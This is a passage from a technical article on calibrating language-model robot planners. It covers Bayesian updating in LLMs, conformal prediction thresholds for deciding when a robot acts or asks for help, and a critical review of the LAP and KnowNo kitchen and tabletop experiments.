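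A robot can still fail to carry out a correct plan. In KnowNo's office-kitchen trials, about 87% of the tasks with a correct plan succeeded. If the same rate applied here, 0.59 would fall to about 0.52 and 0.315 to about 0.27. Mullen and Manocha had no suitable robot with an arm for their 2024 trials, so a person put each chosen object into the robot's basket. Their success rates on the real robot therefore exclude some execution failures, such as dropping an object.

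### Do language models update by Bayes' theorem?

A planner might avoid some of these problems if the language model correctly updated its own probabilities from the evidence. Several studies have tested whether models can do this.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took all the quantities from the same model. One of their categories is novelists. They measured how probable a model finds "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as the end of "My favourite author is". They then measured how probable it finds the phrase "I prefer reading social observers" given each author, and how probable each author becomes once that phrase is in the text. For a pair of classes $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, Bayes' theorem requires

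$$\log \frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log \frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

The left side is the model's actual update, and the right side is the update implied by its own likelihoods. Across 6,460 comparisons per model, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two sides, the slope of the actual updates against the expected ones, and how often both had the same direction. A perfectly consistent model would have a correlation and a slope of 1.

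| Model | Parameters | Correlation | Slope | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 billion | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models were more consistent, but every model updated too little. At a slope of 0.46, evidence that should multiply the odds by 9 multiplies them by about 2.7. Even the best model in the table updated in the wrong direction in about a quarter of cases. Measurement noise in the likelihoods would also flatten the slope, so it may explain part of the shortfall. Imran and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they note that the shortfall was greater when the evidence phrases were less probable. They tested only pretrained models without further training, and none above 15 billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide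 to current commercial models.

*BASIL* (2025) makes a similar comparison using the model's stated probabilities. It asks the model for the prior of an outcome, the likelihood of the evidence if the outcome is true and if it is false, and the posterior, then computes the posterior that the other answers imply. If a model gives a prior of 0.3 and likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, its posterior should be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. A reply of 0.9 would be an overreaction to the evidence, given the model's stated prior and likelihoods. A developer could run this check on a planner in an afternoon, without a robot.

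Another test of whether beliefs are Bayesian is the martingale property, which requires the present probability to equal the average of the probabilities expected after the next observation. If a robot gives 0.6 to the cup being in the cupboard but expects to give 0.8 after looking, whatever it sees, one of those numbers is wrong. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments on artificial data in which modern language models violated this property.

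The newest results are more favourable. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models with and without reasoning, and with and without code execution. They first looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose exactly one of two events must occur, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Someone who uses those probabilities as prices for bets that each pay 1 would spend 1.10 on the pair and get back exactly 1. They also built ProteinWorld, a set of artificial worlds in which a model identifies the class of an invented protein from a series of laboratory measurements. The program that generates each world fixes the prior and the likelihoods, so the researchers can calculate the correct posterior.

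Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' theorem. Modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly in the simpler worlds and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they came close to the right answer even where no exact formula exists. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the external software now used to make language models update correctly may become unnecessary.

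That would save a robot planner very little work, since a few lines of code can multiply five priors by five scores correctly. The difficulty is in the inputs, because no program supplies the true probability that a person who says "my coffee cup" wants the mug. The failure without reasoning matters more for a planner, because KnowNo and LAP read their letter probabilities from a single token, before the model has written any reasoning.

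### Fitting the formula to known answers

A developer who doubts these assumptions can let data decide how much each factor should count. With the letter probability $p^*$, a scene-grounding score $a_s$ and a world-knowledge score $a_w$, the product becomes

$$p(y^i) = \frac{p^*(y^i)^{\alpha}\, a_s(y^i)^{\beta}\, a_w(y^i)^{\gamma}}{\sum_j p^*(y^j)^{\alpha}\, a_s(y^j)^{\beta}\, a_w(y^j)^{\gamma}}$$

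If all three weights are 1, this is the plain product. The developer fits the weights by minimizing the average of $-\log p(\text{right option})$ over tasks with known right answers. A small $\beta$ would suggest that the letter probabilities already reflect most of the scene. If the two scores carry the same information, the fit can lower both $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Scores of 0 need to be raised to a small positive floor before fitting, because the average becomes infinite if any right option has a probability of 0.

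A simpler version sets all three weights to $1/T$, where $T$ is a single number called the temperature. Setting $T = 2$ replaces every joint score in the coffee-cup example with its square root and lowers the mug's posterior from 0.59 to 0.41. Changing the temperature makes the robot more or less confident but never reorders the options. Guo and colleagues, who popularised the method for neural networks, found that it often corrected calibration better than more complicated alternatives. Separate weights can also reorder the options, which is useful if the prior is less reliable than the scores.

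Labelling is fairly quick. Ren and colleagues report that 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. Three weights are also much harder to overfit than a whole language model, and overfitting was the problem with fine-tuning. The developer should still measure calibration only on held-out tasks, since the weights will look better on the tasks used to fit them. Mullen and Manocha don't fit weights in the 2024 version of LAP.

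These labels record which option was right, so the result is the probability that an option is right, not that the robot will carry it out successfully. To predict success, the developer needs a record of actual attempts and a second fit, for example with the Platt scaling that Zollo and Zemel used. That record takes much longer to collect because somebody has to run the robot.

The choice of fitting target matters as much as the formula. Feng and colleagues also fit parameters, but their targets are the language model's own verbal judgements on 128 combinations of factors, with "unlikely" counted as 20% and "very unlikely" as 0%. They report that the resulting probabilities agree with human judgements on 30% more cases than the model's direct estimates do. Fitting to the model's judgements makes them more consistent, but it would not correct an error the model makes consistently. *BayesAgent*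 (2024) instead adds a penalty for miscalibration to its Bayesian inference, and reports better-calibrated confidence on several reasoning tasks.

A fit can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a planner reports 0.8 on every task and is right 95% of the time when the instruction is clear and 65% of the time when it is ambiguous. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous instructions, the planner is perfectly calibrated overall, and no temperature will improve its calibration. In a home where most instructions are ambiguous, it will be overconfident. The developer would have to fit or at least check each kind of task separately, and repeat the work whenever the language model changes.

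### A false assumption can leave the ranking intact

The success of naive Bayes is a good defence of multiplying likelihoods and ignoring the assumptions. This old classification method multiplies the likelihoods of many features as if they were independent. A spam filter of this kind counts "free" and "prize" as separate evidence, although the two words often appear together. Pedro Domingos and Michael Pazzani showed in 1997 that the method can still pick the right class under conditions much weaker than independence, because the right class only has to get the highest estimated probability, even if that estimate is far off. In their tests on standard datasets, it often matched or beat more sophisticated methods, including on data with strong dependence between features.

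The double-counting example fits this defence. The favoured option's posterior comes out as 0.90 when it should be 0.75, but the option ranks first either way, so a robot that always carries out the top option would behave the same.

The options keep their order there because the priors are equal. Suppose instead that the priors are 0.8 and 0.2, and the likelihoods 0.3 and 0.9. Counting the evidence once gives the first option a posterior of 0.57, so it stays ahead. Counting it twice lowers that posterior to 0.31, and the robot picks the other option. Double counting is therefore most dangerous when the user's words favor one option and the scene favors the other, as with the coffee cup.

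Naive Bayes is also known to estimate probabilities poorly. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan observed in 2001 that its estimates tend to be too close to 0 or 1 when features are dependent, and recalibrated them on labelled data. With a cut-off of 0.8, a robot that can ask for help would ask at a confidence of 0.75 and act at 0.90. Raising the cut-off would correct for double counting only if it inflated confidence by the same rule in every task. The inflation depends on how far the model used the list of objects, which can vary between instructions, so two tasks that deserve the same confidence can land on opposite sides of any cut-off.

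## From posterior to action: when to act and when to ask

A robot that has scored its options still needs a rule for deciding whether to act. Mullen and Manocha form a prediction set from every option whose score is above a threshold $t$. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user.

Whether the robot acts or asks depends on which number it compares with the threshold. The table applies the rule to the coffee-cup example with the priors, the joint scores and the posteriors.

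| Score | Mug | Table | Cup | Coffee cup | Left at t = 0.30 | Left at t = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | mug, coffee cup: ask | coffee cup: act |
| Joint score | 0.315 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.045 | mug: act | none: ask |
| Posterior | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.08 | mug: act | mug: act |

If the robot keeps only options whose prior is above 0.30, it asks the user to choose between the mug and a coffee cup that isn't in the room. With a threshold of 0.35, it drops the mug, whose prior is exactly 0.35, and goes after the coffee cup without asking. (KnowNo keeps options that equal the threshold, so it would still ask.) The joint scores and the posteriors both leave only the mug at 0.30. At 0.35 the posteriors still leave the mug, but the joint scores leave no options, even though the mug's joint score is 3.5 times the next highest.

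Under LAP's rule, the robot asks the user a question when the set is empty, but it has no shortlist to offer. In their experiments, Mullen and Manocha count a request for help only when the set has more than one option, so empty sets don't raise the help rate.

Sometimes an empty set is the right result, as in the earlier example where all four listed options name absent objects. None of the joint scores passes the threshold $t$, so the robot asks. But rescaling the scores into a posterior can lift the best option above $t$. A developer who compares the posterior with $t$ can guard against this by also making the robot ask whenever the joint scores have a very small sum. The robot also has to ask if the only option left is "an option not listed here", since that isn't an action.

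Because posteriors sum to 1, at most one can be above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5 or higher, the robot therefore either acts on its top option or has no option above the threshold. Only a lower threshold can leave two or more options for the user to choose between.

### Setting the threshold from labelled tasks

Mullen and Manocha don't settle on one threshold. They try values from 0.0000001 to 0.7 and compare the results, and they refer readers to KnowNo for a way to choose. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, which needs a set of calibration tasks from the same source as the tasks the robot will meet later. For each task the planner writes and scores its options, and a person marks the right one. Ren and colleagues then compute a *nonconformity score*, which is high when the planner gave the right option little confidence:

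$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat{f}(x_i)_{y_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt for task $i$, $y_i$ is the right option and $\hat{f}$ is the planner's confidence. The developer sorts the $N$ scores from smallest to largest, chooses an acceptable error rate $\epsilon$, and takes the score at position

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If this score is $\hat{q}$, the threshold is $1 - \hat{q}$, and the prediction set for a new task contains every option with at least that much confidence.

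With 99 calibration tasks and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose some of the sorted scores look like this:

| Position | Confidence in the right option | Nonconformity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 89 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 91 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 99 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The 90th score is 0.78, so the threshold is 0.22. If the planner uses the posterior as its confidence, only the mug passes the threshold in the coffee-cup example, and the robot picks it up. In a task with posteriors of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, the first two options pass, so the robot asks.

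The method works because the new task comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. If we could score it too, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined list. The prediction set contains the right option whenever that position is among the first 90, which happens with probability 90/100, or slightly more if there are ties. The argument does not depend on what the confidence values mean.

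It also explains why the formula has $N + 1$ instead of $N$. With 100 calibration tasks, taking the 90th score would include the right option with a probability of 90/101, or 89.1%, just short of the 90% target. The corrected formula takes the 91st score and gives 90.1%. The correction has a larger effect when there are very few tasks. With eight tasks and a 10% error rate, the formula requires a ninth score, which doesn't exist, so the robot has to keep every option. With 99 tasks and a 1% error rate, the threshold is the score from the task where the planner did worst.

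### What the guarantee covers

For a new task from the same source, the method guarantees that

$$P\bigl(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})\bigr) \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

where $C$ is the prediction set. If the set has several options, the user picks the right one, so the robot chooses wrongly only when the right option is missing. The share of sets that contain the right option, called the coverage, thereby becomes a success rate, as long as users answer correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action.

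This probability is an average over new tasks and possible calibration sets. A developer usually calibrates once and keeps the threshold, so the coverage they get depends on which 99 tasks they used. When $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and there are no ties, the true coverage after one calibration follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation about 0.03, and one calibration set in a hundred gives coverage below about 0.82. To guarantee 85% coverage for 99% of calibration sets, Ren and colleagues use 400 tasks and aim for about 89%.

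Average coverage can hide large differences between kinds of task. Suppose 80% of requests are clear and 20% are ambiguous, and the prediction set contains the right option for 98% of the clear ones and 58% of the ambiguous ones. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90, which meets a 90% target, but for a user who often gives ambiguous instructions, the set would omit the right option far more than 10% of the time.

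A robot with a 90% guarantee can still be wrong more than 10% of the time when it acts without asking. Suppose it asks on 50 tasks out of 100, and the right option is in the set every time it asks. All ten permitted errors can then fall on the other 50 tasks, making 20% of its unassisted actions wrong.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out every action it chooses. Their robot's control program proposes several sequences of movements. A world model, a network trained to predict what the camera will see, forecasts the result of each sequence, and a vision-language model describes each forecast in words. The vision-language model then answers a multiple-choice question about which description fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. The descriptions cover what the robot's own movements are likely to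 achieve, so if the robot is told to fit a block into a hole and can't, none of them should match the instruction.

The robot's response then depends on which options conformal prediction leaves. If only one movement sequence is left, the robot executes it. If there are several options, it asks the user to clarify. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the correction. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that didn't calibrate the model making the choice. The three responses still depend on the world model, since a wrong forecast can make an impossible action look feasible.

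Yuan and colleagues also treat tasks with several acceptable options differently from KnowNo. Suppose both the Coke and the Pepsi are acceptable, with confidences of 0.6 and 0.3. KnowNo calculates the nonconformity score from the 0.6, because one acceptable option in the set is enough. Yuan and colleagues use the 0.3, so that the set should contain every acceptable option. This lowers the threshold, so the robot asks more questions but is less likely to guess at a preference the user hasn't stated.

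### Plans with several steps

Most household jobs take more than one step, and a threshold that gives the right coverage for each step doesn't ensure the same coverage for the whole plan. If each of three steps has 90% coverage and the errors are independent, all three prediction sets contain the right option in only 0.9³, or about 73%, of plans. The steps also aren't separate calibration tasks, because what the robot does in one step changes what it sees in the next.

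Ren and colleagues solve this by treating a whole plan as one calibration example. Its confidence is the lowest confidence that the planner gave to a right option at any step:

$$\hat{f}(\bar{x})_{\bar{y}} = \min_{t} \hat{f}(x^t)_{y^t}$$

In this formula $t$ counts the steps. A plan whose right options had confidences of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7 gets 0.3, the lowest of the three. The developer calculates the threshold from these plan-level values as before, and the robot applies it at every step. The lowest value passes the threshold exactly when all of them do, so the robot can check each step without having the later ones in advance. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, at least 90% of whole plans have the right option in the set at every step.

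The calibration plans contain only correct earlier actions, but a robot may make a mistake and reach a situation that no calibration plan covers. This doesn't break the guarantee, because the plan has already failed by then and counts as one of the permitted errors. When several actions are acceptable, the guarantee also holds only if the user chooses the acceptable action that the planner ranked highest. Ren and colleagues therefore show the options in order of confidence and ask users to pick the first acceptable one.

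Calibration at each step doesn't imply calibration for a whole run, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show with a counterexample in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose a run has two steps, each is right 90% of the time, and the planner correctly reports 0.9 for both. If the errors always fall in the same runs, 90% of runs succeed, and if they never do, 80% succeed. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.81 in both cases. In experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps were related, so a planner that multiplies its posteriors can misjudge its chance of completing a run successfully.

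### Why a better score still matters

The coverage guarantee would hold for any score, even if a developer replaced the planner's confidence with random numbers. Suppose each of five options gets a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The threshold for 90% coverage would be about 0.1, so each option would pass with probability 0.9 and the average set would contain 4.5 options. The robot would reach 90% coverage but would ask for help almost every time.

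The Bayesian correction therefore can't strengthen KnowNo's guarantee, but it can give right options higher scores and wrong options lower ones, which makes the sets smaller and saves questions. Ren and colleagues cite a theorem that the average set is as small as possible if the confidence in each option equals that option's true probability. However, a smaller average set doesn't always mean fewer questions. Two tasks with sets of one and three options have the same average as two tasks with two options each, but the robot asks once in the first case and twice in the second. Ren and colleagues suggest adapting the method to maximize the number of single-option sets.

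The sets depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose a planner is always overconfident in the same way, so that 0.9 really means 0.7 and 0.8 really means 0.5. Correcting every score would move the threshold too and leave the sets unchanged. Rescaling joint scores into posteriors, however, can change their order because the divisor varies from task to task. A joint score of 0.315 becomes a posterior of 0.59 when the divisor is 0.53, while a higher joint score of 0.40 becomes only 0.44 when the divisor is 0.90. The two kinds of score can therefore produce different sets, and only tests can show which leads the planner to ask fewer questions.

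Any such change to the score requires a new threshold. The joint score multiplies the prior by a feasibility score of at most 1, so it can't exceed the prior. Suppose a developer calibrates on priors and gets a threshold of 0.22. A correct option with a prior of 0.25 passes, but a feasibility score of 0.8 lowers its joint score to 0.20, which is below the threshold. If the developer keeps the old threshold, coverage may fall below 90% even though the new score is better. A new language model or a reworded prompt also requires a new threshold. The calibration tasks must be separate from those used to fit any weights in the score.

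Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, fine-tune the language model itself to produce smaller sets. Each change to the model alters its confidence values, so they recompute the threshold at regular intervals during training. The training rewards confidence in the right action and adds a penalty

$$\psi \times \max(p_{\text{max}} - \delta,\ 0)$$

where $\delta$ is the current threshold, $p_{\text{max}}$ is the confidence in the strongest wrong action, and $\psi$ is close to 1 if the right action passes the threshold and close to 0 if it doesn't. With a threshold of 0.20, a right action at 0.60 and a wrong one at 0.30, the penalty is about 0.10. If the right action is well below the threshold, the penalty almost vanishes, so the model first learns to find the right action and only then to exclude the others. An earlier training method of this kind could stall when the model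 was both wrong and overconfident.

In tests based on a simulated grid world, where an agent follows written instructions, the fine-tuned models asked for help less often than models fine-tuned with the earlier conformal method or without regard to prediction sets. This is more encouraging than the fine-tuning results of Mullen and Manocha, whose robot asked more often about kinds of ambiguity missing from the training data. But a grid world with a fixed list of actions is simpler than a kitchen where the planner writes its own options.

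### When the home differs from the calibration tasks

A robot calibrated in a laboratory kitchen will encounter different objects and ways of speaking in a home. In the example with 98% coverage for clear requests and 58% for ambiguous ones, suppose the share of ambiguous requests rises from 20% to 60%. Overall coverage falls from 90% to 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.58 = 74%, even though the planner and threshold have not changed.

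Statisticians call such a change a distribution shift. One response is to allow for it in advance. If the shift can change the probability of any outcome by at most 5 percentage points, a developer who wants 90% coverage can calibrate for 95%. With 99 tasks, the threshold then comes from the 95th score instead of the 90th, which makes the sets larger. But the developer has to choose the size of the shift before the robot arrives, when nobody knows it. In the example above it is 40 points, and only a threshold that keeps every option would guarantee 90% coverage against every shift of that size.

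Another response, adaptive conformal prediction, adjusts the threshold as the robot learns whether its recent sets contained the right option. The guarantee holds only on average over time, so a robot may make many mistakes after moving to a new home and compensate later by asking too often. That may be acceptable when the robot is fetching drinks but not when it is using a stove.

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) try to measure changes in the surroundings of vehicles and robots that must avoid moving obstacles. They assume that these changes follow something observable, such as traffic density. They train a generative model on varied conditions, use it to produce artificial calibration data for the current density, and add a margin to allow for the model's errors. In simulation, their planner violated safety less often under shifts than one that kept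 a fixed calibration.

A household planner could try the same idea with the number of objects on the counter or the share of recent requests that proved ambiguous. Rahaman and colleagues did not test language-model planners, and ambiguity in a sentence may be harder to measure than traffic. For language-model planners, Wang and colleagues report that *CoFineLLM* held up in hardware experiments with tasks and surroundings unlike those used for training and calibration. These results are evidence about the shifts they tried, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover those shifts.

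### Weighing the cost of a mistake

Conformal prediction starts from a success rate that somebody has chosen. A developer can instead start from the costs of mistakes and questions. If $p$ is the probability that the top option is right, and asking always leads to the right action, the robot should act when the expected cost of an error is below the cost of asking:

$$(1-p)\, C_{\text{error}} < C_{\text{ask}} \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{ask}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

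If the penalty for an error is ten times the penalty for a question, the robot needs a confidence above 0.9 to act without asking. This is the exam rule of Kalai and colleagues with every score lowered by one point, so that a right action scores 0, a question scores −1 and an error scores −10.

The threshold now varies with the stakes. Bringing the wrong cup might be only twice as bad as asking a question, so the robot needs a confidence above 0.5 and can act on the mug's posterior of 0.59. If the cups are fragile and an error is ten times as bad as a question, acting on the mug has an expected loss of 0.41 × 10 = 4.1 questions, so the robot should ask. Putting something in a microwave might require a confidence of 0.99. KnowNo uses the same threshold for all three, unless the developer calibrates separately for each kind of task.

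The cost rule also limits the chance of error in each unassisted action, which a conformal guarantee doesn't. As in the earlier example, a robot with 90% coverage could be wrong in 20% of its unassisted actions. If the planner is calibrated and an error is ten times as bad as a question, fewer than 10% of unassisted actions are wrong under the cost rule.

However, the rule requires $p$ to be calibrated, because an overconfident planner will sometimes act when it should ask. Unlike KnowNo, the rule has no threshold learned from data to correct for overconfidence, so the assumptions behind the posterior matter much more. Developers should check calibration near the threshold, since a planner can have a low expected calibration error and still be badly miscalibrated around 0.9.

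Using the joint score instead of the posterior can also change the decision. If an error is as bad as asking two questions, the planner should act given the mug's posterior of 0.59 but ask given its joint score of 0.315. The joint score is better to use if users often ask for things that aren't there, because it still accounts for the chance that the request is impossible.

Asking doesn't always prevent the error, however. Lin and colleagues argue that a decision to step in should depend on whether it would change the outcome, and not just on how likely the agent is to fail. Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong cup and a 10% chance of choosing correctly but dropping it. If a question counts as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 10, the robot's 15% total chance of failure is above the 10% limit for acting without asking. But asking which cup the user wants can prevent only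 the wrong choice, so it avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and adds a loss of 1. The robot should pick up the cup without asking, unless it can ask the user to lift the cup instead.

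## What the experiments measured

Conformal prediction can reach a chosen success rate with any confidence score, so a better score should let the planner ask fewer questions at the same success rate. Mullen and Manocha tested this in the 2024 version of LAP, using two sets of tasks that Ren and colleagues had built for KnowNo.

### Blocks, bowls and 300 kitchen requests

One set takes place in PyBullet, a physics simulator. A robot arm faces three blocks and three bowls, one of each in blue, green and yellow. Each task starts as a clear goal, such as moving the green block to the left of the blue bowl. The instruction then makes one part of the goal vague:

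- An attribute task replaces the name of an object or colour, so that a bowl becomes a "receptacle" or blue becomes "navy".
- A numeric task asks for "a few" or "some" blocks when the person wants two or three.
- A spatial task says "near" or "next to" when the person has one of four directions in mind.

Only the original goal counts as correct, so on many tasks the robot can't work out the answer from the instruction and the scene, however good its planner is. Suppose the three kinds of task are equally common, and a perfect planner interprets every attribute word correctly, picks the right number half the time and picks the right direction a quarter of the time. Without help, it succeeds on (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or about 58% of tasks. If it asks about directions first, it needs help on about 2% of tasks to reach 60% success and 16% to reach 70%. The real tasks differ slightly, because "lateral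 to" leaves only two directions open and "thing" could mean a block or a bowl.

The kitchen set has 300 tasks. A mobile robot stands at an office counter with three objects on it, drawn from a list of 18 drinks, snacks, fruits, sponges and bowls. Nearby are a microwave, a portable stove, and bins for landfill, compost and recycling. The instructions are of seven types:

| Type | Example | What the robot should do |
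|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Bring me a Coke" | fetch the Coke |
| Plain, indirect | a request for a healthy fruit to munch on | fetch the apple |
| Several right answers | "Bring me a cola" | fetch the Coke or the Pepsi |
| Several right answers, indirect | a request for something with a kick | fetch the Red Bull or the jalapeño chips |
| Unclear place | "Put the Coke in the drawer" | find out which drawer |
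| Unsafe | a request to place the bowl on the stove | avoid the dangerous action |
| Unclear pronoun | a sponge and chips are on the counter, and the user no longer wants to clean with "it" | throw away the sponge |

A planner with good common sense has to guess only about the unclear places. If the types are equally common and each unclear place has two candidates, a perfect planner would succeed on 13 of 14 tasks, or 93%, without asking any questions. The kitchen therefore leaves much more room for improvement than the table.

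For the physical trials, Mullen and Manocha used a ClearPath TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot without an arm. It drove to the chosen object, a person put the object in its basket, and it drove on to the destination. A trial counted as a success if the robot named the right action, came within a metre of the target and turned to face it.

### What LAP saved

The experiments mainly compared KnowNo's letter probabilities with the same probabilities multiplied by a feasibility score. GPT-4 was the planner for both. The table gives the results for the score that worked best in each setting.

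| Setting | Feasibility score | At a success rate of | Help rate, KnowNo | Help rate, LAP | Area, KnowNo | Area, LAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated table | context | 60% | 30.1% | 8.9% | 0.699 | 0.780 |
| Kitchen | prompt × context | 70% | 63% | 42% | 0.67 | 0.72 |

In relative terms, help fell by 70% in the tabletop experiment and by a third in the kitchen experiment. The kitchen figure is the only number in the abstract of the 2025 version, LBAP.

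For the last two columns, Mullen and Manocha plotted the success rate against the help rate at each threshold and measured the area under the resulting curve. If the curve covers every help rate from 0 to 1, the area is the average success rate across them. LAP's advantage at equal help is then about 8 tasks in 100 on the table and 5 in the kitchen, which sounds much smaller than 70% and a third. Both descriptions can be accurate, because if ten extra questions produce only three extra successes, gaining six successes takes twenty extra questions.

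A good planner also has the most to gain on the tabletop tasks at the 60% success rate. By the rough calculation above, a perfect planner would need almost no help there, so most of KnowNo's 30.1% help rate was avoidable, and LAP avoided most of it. At higher success rates, any planner has to ask about directions, and a feasibility score can't replace those questions because all four directions are equally possible and safe.

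Mullen and Manocha don't give confidence intervals or say how many of the 300 kitchen tasks the TurtleBot performed. If each help rate came from 300 tasks, the drop of 21 percentage points would have a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could hardly explain it. With 50 tasks, the standard error would be about 10 points, and the evidence for a real drop would be much weaker. Running both methods on the same tasks would probably make these standard errors somewhat smaller.

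The baseline raises a more serious doubt. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen trials with Google's PaLM 2, KnowNo chose the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Always taking the top option without asking gave the right plan in 62%. A robot that used KnowNo on a random third of its tasks and never asked on the rest would therefore choose the right plan about 70% of the time, with a help rate of roughly 22%. In Mullen and Manocha's trials, reaching that 70% took a help rate of 63% with KnowNo and 42% with LAP.

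This doesn't show that LAP is worse than the original KnowNo, because the language models, robots, and rules for counting help and success all differ. But the baseline did far worse than its developers' results would suggest, and Mullen and Manocha don't discuss why. Perhaps GPT-4's letter probabilities were less useful than PaLM 2's, which left more room for correction. The saving of a third may not carry over to a planner that starts with better probabilities.

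### Which parts made the difference

On the simulated table, the context score, which only checks whether the named objects are on the list, did best. The prompt score was just behind, and the perception score also trailed. Mullen and Manocha attribute this to the context score's certainty, since it gives exactly 0 or 1 while the other scores leave the options closer together. That certainty does no harm when the list is complete and correct. In the kitchen, the prompt and context scores each beat KnowNo, and multiplying them together did better still.

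In two simpler baselines, the model reported its uncertainty directly. When it listed the options that might be right, the success rate on tabletop tasks was below 60%. When it answered only "Certain" or "Uncertain", the success rate on those tasks reached 77%, with a help rate close to LAP's at the same success level. So for simple tasks, asking one question worked nearly as well as using a corrected probability, but it gives users no threshold to adjust when they want more caution.

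Mullen and Manocha repeated the kitchen comparison with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. LAP beat KnowNo with both, and by a wider margin than with GPT-4. At its best performance with GPT-4-Turbo, LAP asked for half as much help as KnowNo. So the advantage didn't shrink steadily as the models improved, but three models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

The experiments also tested whether training could replace the feasibility score. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo for the simulated tasks raised its help rate by 14% on average, mainly because it did worse on kinds of ambiguity held out of the training data. In the kitchen, a model fine-tuned to write the options did poorly on the test tasks. LAP with an untuned GPT-4 beat the tuned models at most success rates. GPT-4 was also the stronger model, so this result supports using the best model available more than it supports any general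 conclusion about fine-tuning.

All of these models date from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have since replaced them. A current model might invent fewer objects, leaving fewer mistakes for the context score to remove. It might also make subtler mistakes that only a better check would catch. *Introspective Planning* and CURE, two other remedies for the same problem, don't include LAP among their baselines, so they don't show whether it would still help. Repeating LAP on a reasoning model would require a substitute for the letter probabilities if the model's interface hides them.

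### What a curve of success against help leaves out

The 2024 version of LAP reports no calibration error, and its curves don't contain enough information to calculate one. The curves, like prediction sets, depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score would leave them unchanged even if it made calibration much worse. The experiments support the claim that LAP reduces the number of questions asked, but other evidence is needed to show that it brings confidence closer to the probability of success.

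Mullen and Manocha also tried a range of thresholds on the test tasks and compared the methods where their success rates matched, but a robot in a home has to fix its threshold before it knows the answers. Ren and colleagues came closer to a home robot's situation when they compared KnowNo with Simple Set, a rule that adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a chosen level. They chose settings that gave the two methods equal success in simulation, then ran the real robot. Both methods produced 87% correct plans. KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials and Simple Set in 81%.

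The success rates that Mullen and Manocha highlight are also low. At 70%, a robot gets three tasks in ten wrong, and Ren and colleagues had aimed for 85% in the same kitchen. Mullen and Manocha say the saving was similar at most success rates, so the result at 70% doesn't seem to be a fluke. However, they chose the best combination of scores after seeing the results on the test tasks, which tends to overstate how well that combination performs.

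The results are also uncertain because the robot asks a question when its prediction set is empty, but the help rate leaves these questions out. Suppose that in 100 tasks, 50 sets have one option, 40 have several and 10 are empty. The right option is in 38 of the single-option sets and 32 of the larger ones. If an empty set counts as a failure without help, the planner has a 70% success rate and a 40% help rate. If the robot does ask, and the person supplies the missing action, the success rate is 80% and the help rate is 50%.

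Whether this change favours LAP depends on how many empty sets each method produces. A joint score can't exceed the prior it came from, so LAP produces at least as many empty sets as KnowNo at the same threshold. At equal success rates, the thresholds differ, so either method could produce more. Publishing the number of empty sets beside each help rate would show which method the change favours.

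Success and help rates also don't measure how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone. At 70% success and 42% help, LAP fails on 30 tasks in 100 and handles 58 without help. If all the failures are among those 58, more than half of its unassisted actions are wrong. If they are all among the 42 tasks where it asked for help, because the right option was missing from the set, none of its unassisted actions are wrong. This calculation ignores empty sets, for which the robot doesn't act.

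*Introspective Planning* criticises the same two measures on other grounds. Suppose a user asks for a soda, and the robot offers a choice of Coke, Sprite and apple. The set contains what the user wants, so the task counts as a success, but the apple has no place in the question. A low help rate can also be a bad sign, since a good planner should ask when an instruction is truly ambiguous. The paper therefore adds several measures, including these:

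| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Exact set rate | how often the set contains all the valid options and no others |
| Overask rate | how often the robot is unsure when the task is unambiguous |
| Overstep rate | how often the robot is wrong when it is certain |
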